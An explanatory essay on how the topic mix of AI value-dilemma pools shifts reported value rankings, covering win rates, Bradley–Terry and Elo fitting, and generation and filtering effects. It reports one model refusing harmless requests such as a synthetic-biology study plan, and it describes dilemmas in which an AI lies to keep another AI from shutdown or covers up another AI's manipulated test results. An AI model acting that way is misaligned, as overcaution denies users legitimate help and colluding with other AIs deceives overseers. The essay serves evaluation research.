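# How the topic mix of a dilemma set affects reported AI value rankings

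## How a set of dilemmas becomes a ranking of values

Language models often have to answer requests in which two values conflict. For example, telling the truth may hurt someone, or keeping a secret may leave someone else in danger. To find out which values a model favours, researchers give it many such dilemmas and count its choices. The result is a value ranking, which is an ordering of values such as honesty, harm avoidance and privacy, inferred from those choices. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, proposed using these rankings as an early warning of risky behaviour and built a pipeline called LitmusValues to produce them.

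A value ranking is an average over the dilemmas the researchers used. If those dilemmas had been about law and the military instead of medicine, the same model might have produced a different ranking. Following a single dilemma through the scoring shows how this could happen.

### From one dilemma to one result

Here is an invented case:

> An AI system answers patients' messages on a cardiac ward. A man who had a heart attack after a car crash last night asks whether his brother, who was driving, is all right. The brother is dead, and the doctor on duty has warned that a severe shock before morning could kill the patient. Should the system tell him?

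In the scenario, the system can either tell the man that his brother died or falsely reply that there is no news yet.

Next, a labeller, usually another language model, assigns values to the actions using a list of definitions. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), for example, defines honesty as being truthful, calibrated and open about uncertainty, and harmlessness as avoiding physical, psychological, cyber or social harm. On those definitions, telling the man supports honesty and the false reply supports harm avoidance. But the man will find out within days that the hospital lied to him, and a labeller that gave weight to this could decide that both actions support harm avoidance.

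The model under test then reads the scenario and picks an action. If it tells the truth, the evaluator records only a win for honesty and a loss for harm avoidance. The entry doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that would have lied if the doctor's warning had been slightly stronger gets the same entry as one that would have told the truth whatever the doctor thought.

Most pipelines force a choice between the two actions, but Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also ran a version in which the model could answer that it had no preference or that it depends, and they excluded those answers from the ranking. Other pipelines don't use actions. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, a researcher who signs as Tim ranks values from ordinary chat questions. An automatic grader scores how strongly each reply expresses two competing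 values, and he treats every question as a contest between them. Because a question's wording can favour one value, he adds a term to the calculation to correct for this.

An action may also support more than one value. A labeller could reasonably say that telling the man the truth supports respect as well as honesty, and that the false reply supports care as well as harm avoidance. If the evaluator pairs every value on the chosen side with every value on the rejected side, a single choice to tell the truth produces four wins: honesty over harm avoidance, honesty over care, respect over harm avoidance and respect over care. Three values on one side and four on the other would produce twelve.

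As a result, the number of contests can be several times the number of decisions, so a ranking based on ten thousand contests may rest on far fewer choices. A value can also win contests because of the other values it is listed with. Respect gets credit here whether or not it had anything to do with the model's choice, and if labellers nearly always list respect with honesty, the two will rise and fall together. Sometimes one value is listed on both sides. In a LitmusValues dilemma about whether to play down another AI system's dangerous behaviour, Chiu and colleagues list protection as a reason for downplaying the risk and as a reason for reporting it, so either choice counts partly for protection and partly against it.

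### Win rates, strengths and ratings

After a few thousand dilemmas the evaluator has a long list of wins and losses, and needs one number per value.

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of a value's contests in which the model chose the action that supports it. If honesty took part in 400 contests and won 260 of them, its win rate is 65%. This figure is easy to check by hand, but it doesn't account for how strong the opposing values were. Suppose privacy also has a win rate of 65%, but nearly all its contests were against creativity, which loses to almost everything, while honesty's were against harm avoidance and fairness. Honesty should rank higher because it won as often against stronger values, but the two win rates are equal.

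The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank players and products from paired comparisons, takes the opposition into account. It gives each value i a strength θᵢ and supposes that the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If honesty has a strength of 0.8 and harm avoidance has a strength of 0.3, the difference is 0.5. The model should then side with honesty in 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%, of the contests between the two. If the strengths were equal, it should side with each in 50%.

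In practice, the evaluator knows the wins and losses but not the strengths, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. A value's Bradley–Terry score therefore depends on which values it was compared with as well as how often it won. The fitted strengths also predict results for pairs that no dilemma in the set compared. If privacy has a strength of −0.4, for example, honesty's is 1.2 higher, so honesty should win about 77% of contests between them.

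Only the differences between strengths are meaningful, because adding 10 to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes this when setting up the same statistical model to rank language models. A score of 0.8 for honesty therefore measures how much an AI model prioritizes honesty relative to the other values on the list, not how much it cares about honesty in absolute terms, and a different list could change the score.

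Many reports give Elo ratings instead. Elo, the system that chess federations use to rate players, multiplies Bradley–Terry differences by about 174, so honesty's lead of 0.5 over harm avoidance becomes a lead of about 87 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The usual way of computing Elo ratings brings in a complication of its own. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set out the procedure for contests between language models, and it works the same way when the contestants are values. Every contestant starts with the same rating. After each contest, the winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, according to the rule

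new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K sets how far a single contest can move a rating. Beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one.

The order of the dilemmas matters because the ratings are updated after each contest. Suppose honesty and harm avoidance both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If honesty wins first, it rises to 1516 and harm avoidance drops to 1484. Honesty is then the slight favourite, so losing the second contest takes about 17.5 points off its rating, and it finishes at 1498.5, three points behind harm avoidance. If the order is reversed, honesty finishes three points ahead. This makes some sense in chess, because players improve and recent games are better evidence of their current form. But a fixed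 language model doesn't improve from one dilemma to the next, and the order of a dilemma file is usually arbitrary.

A three-point difference is small, but values ranked close together may be separated by little more. One remedy, which Boubdir and colleagues use, is to shuffle the same results many times and average the ratings. The other is to fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the contests at once, which makes their order irrelevant. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models on questions about scientific literature, does this and reports the fitted strengths as Elo ratings. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) runs both calculations. Since numbers labelled "Elo" can come from different methods, a careful reader checks which one a report used.

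Tim names two assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model that may well fail for values. The first is transitivity, which means that if honesty tends to beat harm avoidance and harm avoidance tends to beat privacy, honesty must tend to beat privacy. The second is that preferences don't depend on context, so each value has a single strength across medical, legal and military dilemmas. If a model favours honesty in legal cases and harm avoidance in medical ones, the fit still gives each value one number, somewhere between the two patterns, depending on how many cases of each kind were included.

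### Describing the dilemmas and comparing the rankings

The scenario pool is the full set of dilemmas an evaluator gives a model in one evaluation. Each dilemma has a domain, the setting where it takes place, such as medicine, law, education or defence. It also has a plot, and a plot that recurs across dilemmas is called an archetype. The story of the two brothers, for example, is a case of withholding bad news from someone who may not be able to bear it. If the patient were instead a witness about to testify, or a pilot about to land a damaged aircraft, the domain would change but the plot would stay the same.

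A topic cluster is any group of scenarios that an evaluator treats as alike. The scenarios may share a domain, archetype or topic label, have similar wording, or come from the same seed, a short starting question that a writing model expanded into several dilemmas. Evaluators can divide the same pool in several ways, for example by grouping the ward dilemma with other hospital cases or with the witness and pilot dilemmas.

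An evaluator who changes the pool and gets a new ranking also needs a way to express how much has changed. A rank correlation does that. It measures the agreement between two orderings on a scale from 1, for identical orders, to −1, for exactly reversed ones. Kendall's tau is the easiest to compute by hand. Suppose two pools give these ranks for the same model:

| Value | Rank in pool A | Rank in pool B |
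|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 3 |
| Harm avoidance | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Fairness | 4 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 5 |

Five values make ten pairs. The two pools give opposite orders for honesty and harm avoidance and for honesty and privacy, but the same order for the other eight pairs. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Spearman's rho, the other common measure, uses the distances between ranks and is 0.7 for the same table.

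The two pools produce different top values despite a tau of 0.6, which suggests fair agreement. Tau gives disagreements at the top of a ranking the same weight as those at the bottom. It would also have been 0.6 if honesty and harm avoidance had kept the first two places and autonomy had moved from fifth to third. Anyone who mainly wants to know which value a model puts first should look at the rankings themselves as well as tau.

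### Priorities over which situations?

If two pools of dilemmas produce opposite rankings of honesty and harm avoidance, readers can't tell whether something is wrong with either ranking until the evaluator specifies which population of situations it is meant to describe. There are at least three candidates.

The ranking may describe only the pool itself. On these dilemmas, with these labels, the model chose the honest action more often than the harm-avoiding one. The main uncertainty in that claim is that the model might answer some of the same dilemmas differently on a second run. An evaluator can extend the claim slightly to further dilemmas of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US government's standards institute, separates these two quantities for ordinary benchmarks, where answers are right or wrong. It distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of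 questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which is more uncertain because the choice of questions also matters. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same distinction for prediction models, between the error measured on a test set and the error expected on new cases from a population. The distinction also applies to dilemmas, even though they have no answer key. But the population is odd if a language model wrote the pool, because it consists of whatever else that model would have written under the same instructions, and it's hard to see why anyone should care about those dilemmas for their own sake.

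The hospital with the cardiac ward wants to know how the model will respond to its patients' messages. Many of those will be about appointments and tablets and involve no conflict of values. Others will involve conflicts over matters such as bad news or relatives' requests for records, but the dilemma pool can't show how common each kind will be at that hospital. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the general point about benchmarks of ability that the same result may support a claim about further items built on the same template well but give very little support to a claim about open-ended professional work. In his view, it makes no sense to call a benchmark trustworthy without naming the cases someone wants to extend it to.

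The most ambitious claim is that the model "values honesty above harm avoidance" in general, whatever the kind or source of dilemma. Reynolds uses an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why this is hard to establish. Any set of observations fits many generalisations that agree on every case seen so far but differ on the next one. If all the dilemmas came from hospitals, the choices fit "prefers honesty to harm avoidance" and "prefers honesty to harm avoidance in hospitals" equally well. A thousand more hospital dilemmas won't distinguish the two, but a handful from elsewhere might. There is also no agreed catalogue of the situations a model could face and how often each occurs, so an evaluator who makes the general claim has to choose a mix of situations and defend it, or show that the ranking holds under any mix a reasonable critic might propose.

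If pool A is mostly medical and pool B mostly military, both rankings can be correct descriptions of their own pools. The hospital can ignore pool B and check how closely pool A resembles its own messages. But pool B is a counterexample to the general claim that the model values honesty above harm avoidance, unless the difference between the two rankings is small enough to be due to chance.

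## Two ways the topic mix changes the ranking

Suppose an evaluator doubles the number of medical dilemmas in a pool and honesty falls from first place to second. The model may favour honesty less in medical dilemmas than in others, so the extra ones lower honesty's average. Or medical dilemmas may pair honesty with values that the model prefers to it in any setting. If only the competing values differ between topics, the evaluator can often correct for that, but if the model's preferences differ, the ranking depends on how much weight medical dilemmas get.

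### When preferences differ by topic

Take only the contests between honesty and harm avoidance, and suppose honesty wins 40% of them in medical dilemmas and 75% in workplace dilemmas. If 70% of the contests are medical, honesty's overall rate is

0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 75% = 50.5%

and it ranks above harm avoidance. If 75% of the contests are medical, its rate is 48.75% and it ranks below. The model's behaviour within each topic is the same in both pools.

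The general formula is

p = Σ wₖpₖ

where p is honesty's overall rate, pₖ is its rate in topic k, and wₖ is the weight of that topic, meaning the share of the contests that come from it. With a medical weight of w, the overall rate in the example is 0.75 − 0.35w. This equals one half when w is 0.25/0.35, or 71.4%, which is the reversal share, the weight on one topic at which two values change places. Anyone can compute it from published data that give results by topic.

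The model chooses harm avoidance over honesty in three out of five medical contests, but honesty over harm avoidance in three out of four workplace ones. A reader who saw only the 50.5% figure would probably conclude that the model has no preference between the two values.

The weights are shares of contests, which can differ a lot from shares of dilemmas. Suppose a pool has 500 medical and 500 workplace dilemmas, but honesty conflicts with harm avoidance in 400 of the medical ones and only 140 of the workplace ones. Medicine has 74% of the weight, and honesty wins 265 of the 540 contests, or 49%. Harm avoidance comes out ahead, as it would in a mostly medical pool, even though the evaluator could truthfully describe the pool as half medical.

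Critics of a topic mix often can't say what the right one would be, but it is still possible to limit how far the rate could move. If the weights change from wₖ to w′ₖ, the overall rate changes by Σ(w′ₖ − wₖ)pₖ. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the changes in weight add up to 0, and subtracting the same number c from every pₖ leaves the total as it was. Let c be the point halfway between the highest and lowest topic rates. No pₖ is further from c than half the gap between those two rates, so the overall rate can't change by more than

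½ Σ|w′ₖ − wₖ| × (highest pₖ − lowest pₖ)

The first part, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, is the share of contests that would have to switch topic to turn the old mix into the new one. In the example, medicine gains 5% of the weight and the workplace loses 5%, so the share is 5%. Multiplying this share by the 35-point gap gives 1.75 points, exactly the fall from 50.5% to 48.75%.

The limit is exact when there are two topics, because any weight taken from one goes to the other, but it is usually conservative when there are more. For example, if the pool also had legal dilemmas and honesty won 55% of them, moving 5% of the weight from law to medicine would lower honesty's rate by only 0.75 points.

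The limit is useful because it doesn't depend on which topics gain weight. If everyone agrees that at most 10% of the contests belong in other topics, and the topic rates span 35 points, the overall rate can be off by at most 3.5 points. Honesty would keep its lead if it won 55% of the contests, but might lose it at 52%. Finding that span requires measuring how priorities differ between domains.

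### When topics bring different opponents

Now suppose the model's preferences are the same in every topic. Honesty beats autonomy in 80% of their contests. Harm avoidance beats honesty in 60% and autonomy in 85.7%, so it is the strongest of the three. But the pool has few dilemmas in which harm avoidance meets autonomy:

| Contest | Number | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty against autonomy | 90 | Honesty wins 72 |
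| Harm avoidance against honesty | 30 | Harm avoidance wins 18 |
| Harm avoidance against autonomy | 10 | Harm avoidance wins 8.6 |

Honesty has the highest win rate, winning 84 of its 120 contests (70%), while harm avoidance wins 26.6 of its 40 (66.4%). With the same preferences but an equal number of contests for each pair, honesty would win 60% and harm avoidance 72.9%. Honesty did better in the original pool because three quarters of its contests were against autonomy, the weakest value, while three quarters of harm avoidance's were against honesty.

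In real dilemmas, the values that a given value competes against vary by topic. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the value behind each option. Security often clashed with growth and self-actualization on the career forum, but more with connection, respect and commitment on the friendship, men's and women's forums. All three language models they tested on the dilemmas tended to put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection. Adding more career questions would therefore set security against values these models favour more often. Security's win rate would probably fall even if the models treated every pair of values the same way on all four forums.

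Win rates can also mislead because values can differ in how their contests are spread across topics. Suppose honesty wins 45% of its medical contests and privacy 40%, while in the workplace honesty wins 80% and privacy 75%. Honesty does better in both topics, but if 80% of honesty's contests are medical and only 20% of privacy's are, honesty's overall win rate is 52% and privacy's is 68%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

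One remedy is to compute a rate for each pair of values and then average over opponents with equal weight. Chen and colleagues do this for the four broad values at the top of their scheme, and in the example above it would give the corrected figures of 60% and 72.9%. But this averaging doesn't remove differences in preference between topics. Each pair's rate in their overall results still mixes the four forums, and the women's forum supplied 54% of the posts. They also compute the rates separately for each forum, so readers can check whether the rates differ between forums.

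An evaluator can also design the pool so that each value faces the same opponents in every topic. PRISM, a benchmark that ranks AI models' values, does this by crossing seven professional domains with all 45 pairs of ten values, 15 levels of severity and four time frames for the decision, which makes about 18,900 scenarios (*PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, 2026). The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, and *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) defines them. Security faces the same nine opponents equally often in medicine, law and defence, so a difference in its win rate between those domains can't come from the choice of opponents. The overall ranking still gives each domain a seventh of the weight, and a user who cares mostly about medicine might want a different average.

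### How Bradley–Terry scores correct for opponents

Most existing pools aren't balanced like this, so evaluators rely on the Bradley–Terry model to adjust for the strength of each value's opponents. The adjustment is exact in the example with honesty, harm avoidance and autonomy because a single set of strengths fits all three pairs.

Expressed as odds, honesty beats autonomy 4 to 1, and harm avoidance beats honesty 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along a chain, so harm avoidance should beat autonomy 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. If autonomy has a strength of 0, honesty's strength is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and harm avoidance's is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79.

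The best-fitting strengths are those that make every value's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, a condition that Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set out for sports teams. For each value i it says

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(p̄ᵢⱼ − σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)) = 0

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of contests between values i and j, p̄ᵢⱼ is the share that i won across all topics, and σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) is the share predicted from their strengths, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) as before.

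With the strengths above, honesty should win 80% of 90 contests and 40% of 30, for a total of 84, which is the number it actually won. The prediction is also right for each pair separately, so every bracket is zero. The contest counts only multiply those zeros, so the same strengths satisfy the condition whether the pool has 90 contests between honesty and autonomy or 9,000. In a real pool, the counts would still affect precision, since ten contests give only a rough estimate of a rate, but they wouldn't systematically raise or lower the scores.

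Hamilton and colleagues also describe the correction in terms of "effective" matches. An easy contest counts as more than one match and a hard one as less, in proportion to the chance of winning it. Honesty's 120 contests were mostly against a weak opponent, so they count as 140, and its 84 wins give it a win rate of 60%. Harm avoidance faced stronger opponents than average, so its 40 contests count as about 36.5, and its win rate rises to 72.9%. Equal numbers of contests would have given the same rates.

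The correction needs contests that connect the values. If medical dilemmas only compared honesty with harm avoidance, and military ones only compared loyalty with obedience, the results would not show whether honesty was stronger than loyalty. Butler and Whelan note that any predicted result between the two groups would then fit the data equally well. A few dilemmas comparing honesty with loyalty would make the comparison possible, but the position of both military values relative to both medical ones would depend on those few dilemmas.

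### When the strengths vary by topic

If a value is stronger in some topics than in others, one set of strengths may not fit every pair. When it doesn't, the bracketed terms in the condition can't all be zero, and the contest counts determine how the errors balance.

Suppose the model treats workplace dilemmas as in the previous example. In the pool's workplace contests, honesty wins 80 of 100 against autonomy, and harm avoidance wins 60 of 100 against honesty. All the contests between harm avoidance and autonomy come from medical dilemmas about patients who refuse treatment. The model gives autonomy more weight in these dilemmas than in workplace ones, so harm avoidance wins only 60% of them. None of the medical dilemmas involves honesty. The table shows how the Bradley–Terry scores change as the evaluator adds medical contests.

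| Medical contests | Harm avoidance's lead over honesty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 300 | −0.12 |

Medical dilemmas that don't involve honesty reverse the order of honesty and harm avoidance, a total shift of about 90 Elo points. Harm avoidance did worse against autonomy in medicine than expected from its workplace results, so its score falls as more medical dilemmas are added.

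In the row with 100 medical contests, honesty and harm avoidance tie at 0.85 above autonomy. Equal strengths predict that each wins 50 of the 100 contests between them, and a lead of 0.85 predicts that each wins 70 of its 100 contests against autonomy. The predicted total of 120 wins each matches the actual totals, which are 40 + 80 for honesty and 60 + 60 for harm avoidance. But the prediction for each pair is wrong by ten percentage points. Honesty actually won 40% against harm avoidance and 80% against autonomy, and harm avoidance won 60% against autonomy. These errors cancel in each value's total. If the evaluator triples the medical contests, an error in the medical pair counts three times as much, so the fit has to reduce it, which makes the errors in the other pairs larger.

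Both values have an ordinary win rate of 60% in the first row and the last three rows of the table. In this pool, the Bradley–Terry scores are more sensitive to the topic mix than the win rates they are meant to improve on.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a more extreme example with five imaginary players. The second player beats the third 60% of the time and does at least as well as the third against everyone else. But the two never play each other. The second plays only the first and the fourth, while the third plays only the fifth and beats it 99% of the time. Even with unlimited games, the fit gives the third player a score of 4.60 and the second 0.89, the reverse of their true order. The usual error bars didn't reveal the error. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and resampled them, the intervals were 4.18 to 4.68 for the third player and 0.72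 to 1.17 for the second. A value that appears in only one topic, against one weak opponent, could get an inflated score in the same way.

Random pairing would prevent this kind of schedule. Tang and colleagues prove that if the chance of two players meeting depends only on how often each one plays, Bradley–Terry scores give the same order as average win rates, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result for systems that learn from people's choices between chatbot answers. The resulting order matches the Borda rule from voting theory, which ranks each candidate by its average performance against the others.

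An average over opponents still depends on which values are included as opponents. Suppose a labeller splits autonomy into two values, autonomy and self-determination, and lists both wherever it used to list one. Honesty and harm avoidance, which were tied in the pool with 100 medical contests, now each have 200 contests against autonomy or self-determination. Honesty moves ahead by 0.22, although the dilemmas and the model's choices are the same. Medical dilemmas might well involve several near-synonyms for autonomy, including consent and self-determination, where workplace dilemmas involve only one.

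*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a standard form of the Bradley–Terry fit has this weakness when it is fitted to people's choices between answers and near-copies of an answer are added to the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and an evaluator of values would likewise have to decide whether autonomy and consent are similar enough to share their weight.

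It isn't known how often one set of strengths fits an AI model's value choices across topics. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight collections of real results, including chess, tennis and people's votes between chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. Elo ratings still predicted results well in several of them, so the Bradley–Terry model can be useful even when it is wrong. Tim fitted strengths to 90% of the contests between values and used them to predict the winners of the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. The low figure could mean that o4-mini's priorities change with context, or that it has only weak preferences between many values. Grok-4's result doesn't show that its strengths would fit a different topic mix, because Tim chose the test contests at random from the same dataset.

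### When the mix can and can't matter

The topic mix doesn't affect Bradley–Terry scores, apart from chance, if every pair of values has the same rate in every topic and one set of strengths reproduces all those rates. Equal rates alone aren't enough. If the rates of 80%, 60% and 60% in the medical example held in every topic, no single set of strengths would fit them, and the scores would still depend on the number of contests for each pair. Ordinary win rates can change with the topic mix even when both conditions hold, because a value may face stronger or weaker opponents in different topics.

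When preferences do vary by topic, the order of two values reverses most easily if they are nearly tied and the leader's win rate differs widely between topics. The smallest share of contests that must change topic before the order can reverse is the leader's margin over 50% divided by the gap between its highest and lowest topic win rates. If honesty wins 50.5% of contests and its gap is 35 points, moving 1.4% of the contests to other topics could erase its lead. If it wins 60%, at least 29% would have to move. With a gap of only 8 points, a value that wins 60% overall must win more than half its contests in every topic, so it would keep its lead under any mix of the same topics.

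Fitted scores have no such simple limit, but small changes in the data can reverse close scores there too. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first, and pairs of models with similar scores were the easiest to reverse. These were rankings of models rather than values, and Huang and colleagues chose the votes that would change the ranking most, whereas a change in topic mix adds or removes contests without regard to their results. But a new mix can easily change the weight of a tenth of the pool, thousands of times the share of votes they removed.

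## Where a pool's topic mix comes from and how topics are assigned

Evaluators usually give a language model some starting material, ask it to write dilemmas, and discard the ones they can't use. Each of these steps affects the topic mix, and evaluators rarely set a target for it in advance, such as 40% medical dilemmas. To measure the mix, they then have to sort the finished dilemmas into topics.

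### Seeds and writing models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, built a pool of more than 410,000 questions designed to force a model to trade one value against another. They used the questions to look for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

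"Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" started with a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had extracted from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Some are as specific as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". The study drew 150,000 random pairs from this list, just under 3% of all possible pairs, and asked a language model to write a user's question in which the two values conflict. The request didn't specify a topic.

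The values suggest topics anyway. For task adherence and business optimization, the writing model wrote a request for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. For responsible creativity and moral instruction, it wrote a request for a story that makes shoplifting look exciting. The mix therefore depends on how finely the list divides each area of life. If a tenth of the listed values concerned business, 19% of randomly drawn pairs would include at least one of them. Splitting "business optimization" into five near-synonyms would raise that figure, even if users asked no more business questions than before. The values come from real conversations, but a uniform draw gives each one the same chance of selection, regardless of how often it came up.

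The writing model supplies the rest of the scenario. Because models differ in style and in the topics they tend to write about, Zhang and colleagues split the writing about equally between Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Suppose 30% of one model's questions are about the workplace, compared with 12% and 9% for the other two. The combined pool would be 17% workplace questions, while a pool written by the first model alone would have nearly twice that share. Using three models makes the mix less dependent on any one of them, but it is still an average of what the three tend to write about, which may be far from what users ask about. An evaluator who records which model wrote each question can easily check whether the value ranking differs between the three models' questions.

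Many of the first questions were too easy. If a user asks for a model's favourite piece of music, little is at stake and the model can decline. The researchers therefore asked for two more versions of every question, each leaning strongly toward one of the two values. This tripled the number of questions but added few new topics, since the three versions normally share a subject. It can still affect the mix indirectly, because the writing model may refuse to write some versions, such as one that turns a neutral question about pest control into a request for a banned poison.

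### What refusals and filters remove

The pool would have had 450,000 questions if every attempt had succeeded, but refusals and incomplete outputs removed up to 9% of them. Zhang and colleagues report that safety measures blocked many of the high-risk requests, leaving too few questions about real biological and chemical dangers. A loss of that size would hardly matter if it were spread evenly across topics.

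The next filter kept questions on which models disagreed. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. For each of a question's two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (extreme opposition to the value) to 6 (extreme support), and the researchers used these scales to score the twelve responses. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and took the larger one as the question's disagreement score. The cut-off was 1.5, so on every question kept, at least two models' scores must differ by three or more points.

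Selecting questions on which models disagree makes sense for finding gaps in a specification, because models trained on the same clear rule should answer alike. It is less suitable for ranking values, because it selects questions by how the models answered them. Suppose 1,000 questions set honesty against creativity. All twelve models side with honesty in 800 of them and split evenly in the other 200. Honesty wins 90% of the contests in the full pool, but only 50% in the 200 questions the filter keeps. Zhang and colleagues use the high-disagreement questions to compare how often the twelve models express each of 26 broad values, so their counts describe the models' priorities in contested cases.

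The filter also favours topics on which the chosen models differ. Claude 4 Opus ran with an additional safety system aimed mainly at biological weapons, and it refused some harmless requests, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. This was the main source of its systematic differences from Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics. One filtered set contains 9,245 questions on which those two models disagreed strongly, so it may well have a larger share of biology than the original pool.

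It is possible to follow a topic's share through several steps. If topic k has share wₖ before a step and a fraction sₖ of its scenarios survive, its share afterwards is

wₖsₖ / Σ wⱼsⱼ

Suppose biology makes up 4% of the attempted questions. The writing model completes half of these and 95% of the others, so biology's share falls to 2.1%. The disagreement filter then keeps 30% of the biology questions and 10% of the rest, which raises biology's share to 6.2%. The kind of biology question has also changed, because the most dangerous requests never entered the pool and many of the remaining questions are harmless ones that one model refused. Reweighting biology back to 4% would correct its share but not this change in the questions.

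Removing near-duplicates changes the mix again. Zhang and colleagues did this using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Their method, k-center selection, starts with one question, then repeatedly adds the question farthest from those already chosen, until every remaining question is close to a chosen one. This removes many questions from groups of similar ones and keeps those unlike any others. If a pool has 1,000 workplace questions that are variations on 100 stories, and 200 defence questions that are all distinct, selection could leave 100 workplace questions and all 200 defence questions, raising defence from 17% of the pool to 67%.

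They also multiplied each distance by the disagreement score and stopped at 0.8. Two questions that both score 1.5 must be more than 0.53 apart for both to be kept, but two that score 2.5 need only be more than 0.32 apart. Topics that divide the models therefore keep more of their near-duplicates. After both filters, 43,960 questions remained in the main high-disagreement set, about 11% of the pool. The paper gives refusal rates for several sensitive topics but not each topic's share of the questions, so readers can't work out the topic weights behind its value counts.

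### Ten dilemmas from every seed

Chiu and colleagues built AIRiskDilemmas, the pool for their LitmusValues rankings, from 1,040 simple two-option questions in an existing test of AI risk. Each question already contained a plot. For example, one asks whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten dilemmas. One dilemma from this question is about an AI system that discovers that another AI, which is developing treatments for incurable diseases, has been manipulating its test results.

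The seeds largely determined the archetypes, and the writing model chose the settings. If 200 of the seeds were about shutting down an AI, about 2,000 of the 10,400 dilemmas would be too, whatever their domain. The finished pool spans nine domains, including healthcare, science and education. To get this variety, the researchers showed the model the dilemmas it had already written for a seed and asked for a completely different scenario.

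This probably spreads the settings more evenly than ten independent requests would, since a model that tends to choose hospitals has to choose other settings after the first one or two. The domain mix therefore also depends on the number of dilemmas per seed. With two per seed instead of ten, the settings the model chooses most often would probably make up more of the pool.

The researchers also told the model to make each dilemma hard to decide, with no definite answer. A real hospital or school has many easy cases, and this instruction leaves most of them out.

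To limit the cost of testing, Chiu and colleagues then drew 3,000 dilemmas at random. A random draw doesn't favour any topic, unlike refusals or a disagreement filter. A domain that makes up 10% of the full pool would make up about 9.1% to 10.9% of the sample in 95% of such draws. On average, a seed keeps about three of its ten dilemmas, and about 35 seeds would lose all of theirs by chance.

You can still tell little from a domain's share about what its dilemmas involve. The earlier dilemma about playing down another AI system's dangerous behaviour is also set in healthcare, but like the story about manipulated test results, it is about covering up for another AI. A hospital that wants to know how a chatbot would answer patients' questions could learn very little from either dilemma, even if healthcare were the largest domain in the pool.

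### Fixing the mix in advance

An evaluator can instead start with a list of topics and request the same number of dilemmas focused on each value in each topic. With ten values, 30 topics and ten dilemmas per combination, this gives 3,000 dilemmas. PRISM's grid of domains and value pairs is a stricter version that also balances which opposing values each value is paired with.

The main benefit is that it prevents confounding, which occurs when a value appears mainly in one topic and its results can't be separated from that topic's effect. Suppose loyalty appears in 200 contests, 190 of them in military dilemmas, where it wins 30% of the time. The model may give loyalty a low priority everywhere, or it may reject loyalty mainly in military dilemmas, where being loyal often means covering up for a fellow soldier. Only the ten contests from other topics can distinguish these explanations. If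 loyalty wins six of them, the second looks more likely, but ten contests are so few that its true win rate outside military dilemmas could easily be 35% or 80%.

If all 200 contests were military, they would provide no evidence about loyalty in other topics, and neither reweighting nor a Bradley–Terry fit could supply any.

Randomly pairing values doesn't solve this problem either. In the pool that Zhang and colleagues built, each value appears in about 90 of the 150,000 pairs, alongside a wide variety of other values, so it is largely not tied to particular ones. But the writing model picks a topic to suit each pair, so "national sovereignty" will probably lead to questions about international politics almost regardless of the other value.

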